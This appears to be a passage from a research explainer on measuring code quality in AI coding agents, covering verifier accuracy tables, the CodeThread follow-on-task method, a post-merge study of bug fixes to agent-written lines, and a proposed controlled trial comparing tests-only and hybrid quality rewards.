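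If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the probability is 73%. The main test measured how often the better program in a pair got the higher score, across about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
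| Themis, 8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B, a general reward model | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| 8B model trained on correctness pairs only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |

A verifier trained only to recognise correct code learns to recognise clean code only weakly. In the last row, its accuracy on readability and maintainability is 62.3%, compared with 86.1% for a model of the same size trained on all five criteria.

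The largest model's 87.6% accuracy combines very different results from two sources. It was 90.2% accurate on 1,371 pairs collected in much the same way as the training data, though from other projects and later dates. On 128 pairs from NoFunEval, a separate benchmark of maintainability fixes confirmed with the analyser CodeQL, its accuracy was 59.4% (76 pairs). The model may have learned to recognise the kinds of tidying that developers describe in commit messages better than maintainability in general. These pairs, each made up of two versions of one file, also differ from a group of attempts in training, which contains several independent solutions.

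Paul and colleagues tested how well the models rank contest solutions and resist misleading edits, but both tests concern correctness. Kadam found no well-documented study that used such a model as a reward in reinforcement learning and then measured readability or maintainability with independent instruments.

### Whether the next change succeeds

One way to measure maintainability directly is to have someone change the code. CodeThread, the method behind *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two consecutive ones:

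1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions involved and keep only their names and inputs. An agent then writes the missing code from a description.
2. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and still fails all the fail-to-pass tests. It then works as the original did, and the benchmark's issue remains to be solved.
3. The same model tries to solve that issue twice, once starting from the original human code and once from the agent's version. The benchmark's usual tests decide whether it succeeded.

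Adding up the published results for the 406 tasks that all four models could be compared on gives these success rates:

| Model | Starting from human code | Starting from agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | 47.0% | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 52.2% | 42.6% | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53.4% | 47.3% | −6.2 points |

The average loss was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). Each model tried each task once per condition, so chance accounts for some of the individual outcomes. Still, in 64.3% of the 454 cases where only one starting point led to success, that starting point was the human code.

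Small differences in how the agent's code checked its inputs and handled errors were the clearest predictors of which cases went wrong. Standard measures of complexity and length mostly didn't explain the failures, so a reward for low complexity would probably miss much of the problem.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The final tests came from the human project and may depend on details of its code that an equally good rewrite would change. The human code, and even its later fix, may also have been in the models' training data. Comparing two agents' versions would not give either side these advantages, so CodeThread is better suited to comparing two rewards than to comparing agents with people.

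### What happens after a merge

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' commits by author name and signature. They then tracked each added line until a later commit changed or deleted it, and classified that later commit by its purpose.

The comparison uses hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.5 for a given kind of change means that agent-written lines undergo it at 1.5 times the rate of human-written lines of the same age. The estimates compare lines within the same project and adjust for file type.

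| Later change | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change or deletion | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |

Lines written by agents were thus not clearly more likely to change overall, but bug fixes changed more of them within 180 days (4.0%, compared with 2.7% of lines written by people). A study that counted only surviving lines would have missed this difference. Agents' commits also introduced severe security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line, although that figure depends on an analyser.

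Changes to style or formatting were about half as common for agents' lines. Developers may care less about the style of agents' code, or the code may already follow the conventions. If it already follows them, rewarding agents for fewer style warnings addresses a problem their code mostly doesn't have.

Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, which could account for some of the extra bug fixes. Some commits labelled human also contain AI-written code, which would make the measured difference too small. The maintenance burden from agents' code was about 6% greater for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review.

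### A trial of a hybrid reward

Neither CodeThread nor the post-merge study compares models trained with different rewards, but a trial that did could use both kinds of measurement. Developers would train one base model on the same tasks in two ways, with tests alone and with tests plus a quality score. Because grading quality takes compute, the tests-only version should get extra attempts or training steps to make total compute equal. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, and the developers should decide in advance which checkpoint to evaluate.

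Two further controls would help to explain any gain. The first is to shuffle the quality scores among the passing attempts, which tests whether the scores' content matters or any difference in score would have the same effect. The second is to have the quality grader choose among several patches from the tests-only model. If this works as well as training on the new score, Kadam's results for analyser warnings would extend to that score.

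Maintainers would then review patches for new issues in their own projects, as they did in METR's study, without knowing which model wrote each patch or which criteria the reward used. For each patch, they would say whether they would merge it and what they would change before merging. The main result should be the share of all issues for which the model's patch passes the tests and a maintainer would merge it. Comparing only passing patches could be misleading, because a model that solves more hard issues may also produce more awkward solutions.

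Such a trial would need about 390 patches per model to detect a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, if the reviews are independent. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take only about 93 per model. For comparison, METR's maintainers reviewed 296 patches in total.

For the later changes, a separate agent would attempt the same follow-on task on top of each model's patch, and people would repeat a sample of the tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference in success rate around 50% requires roughly 1,600 attempts per model, which is feasible for agents but expensive for people. Testing both patches on the same tasks should reduce that number somewhat.

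A company that already uses coding agents could randomly assign incoming requests to the two models and count bug fixes to the merged lines over six months. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the post-merge study, which is that agents and people may receive different work. The company would need many separate requests, because one faulty patch can leave hundreds of lines that need fixing.
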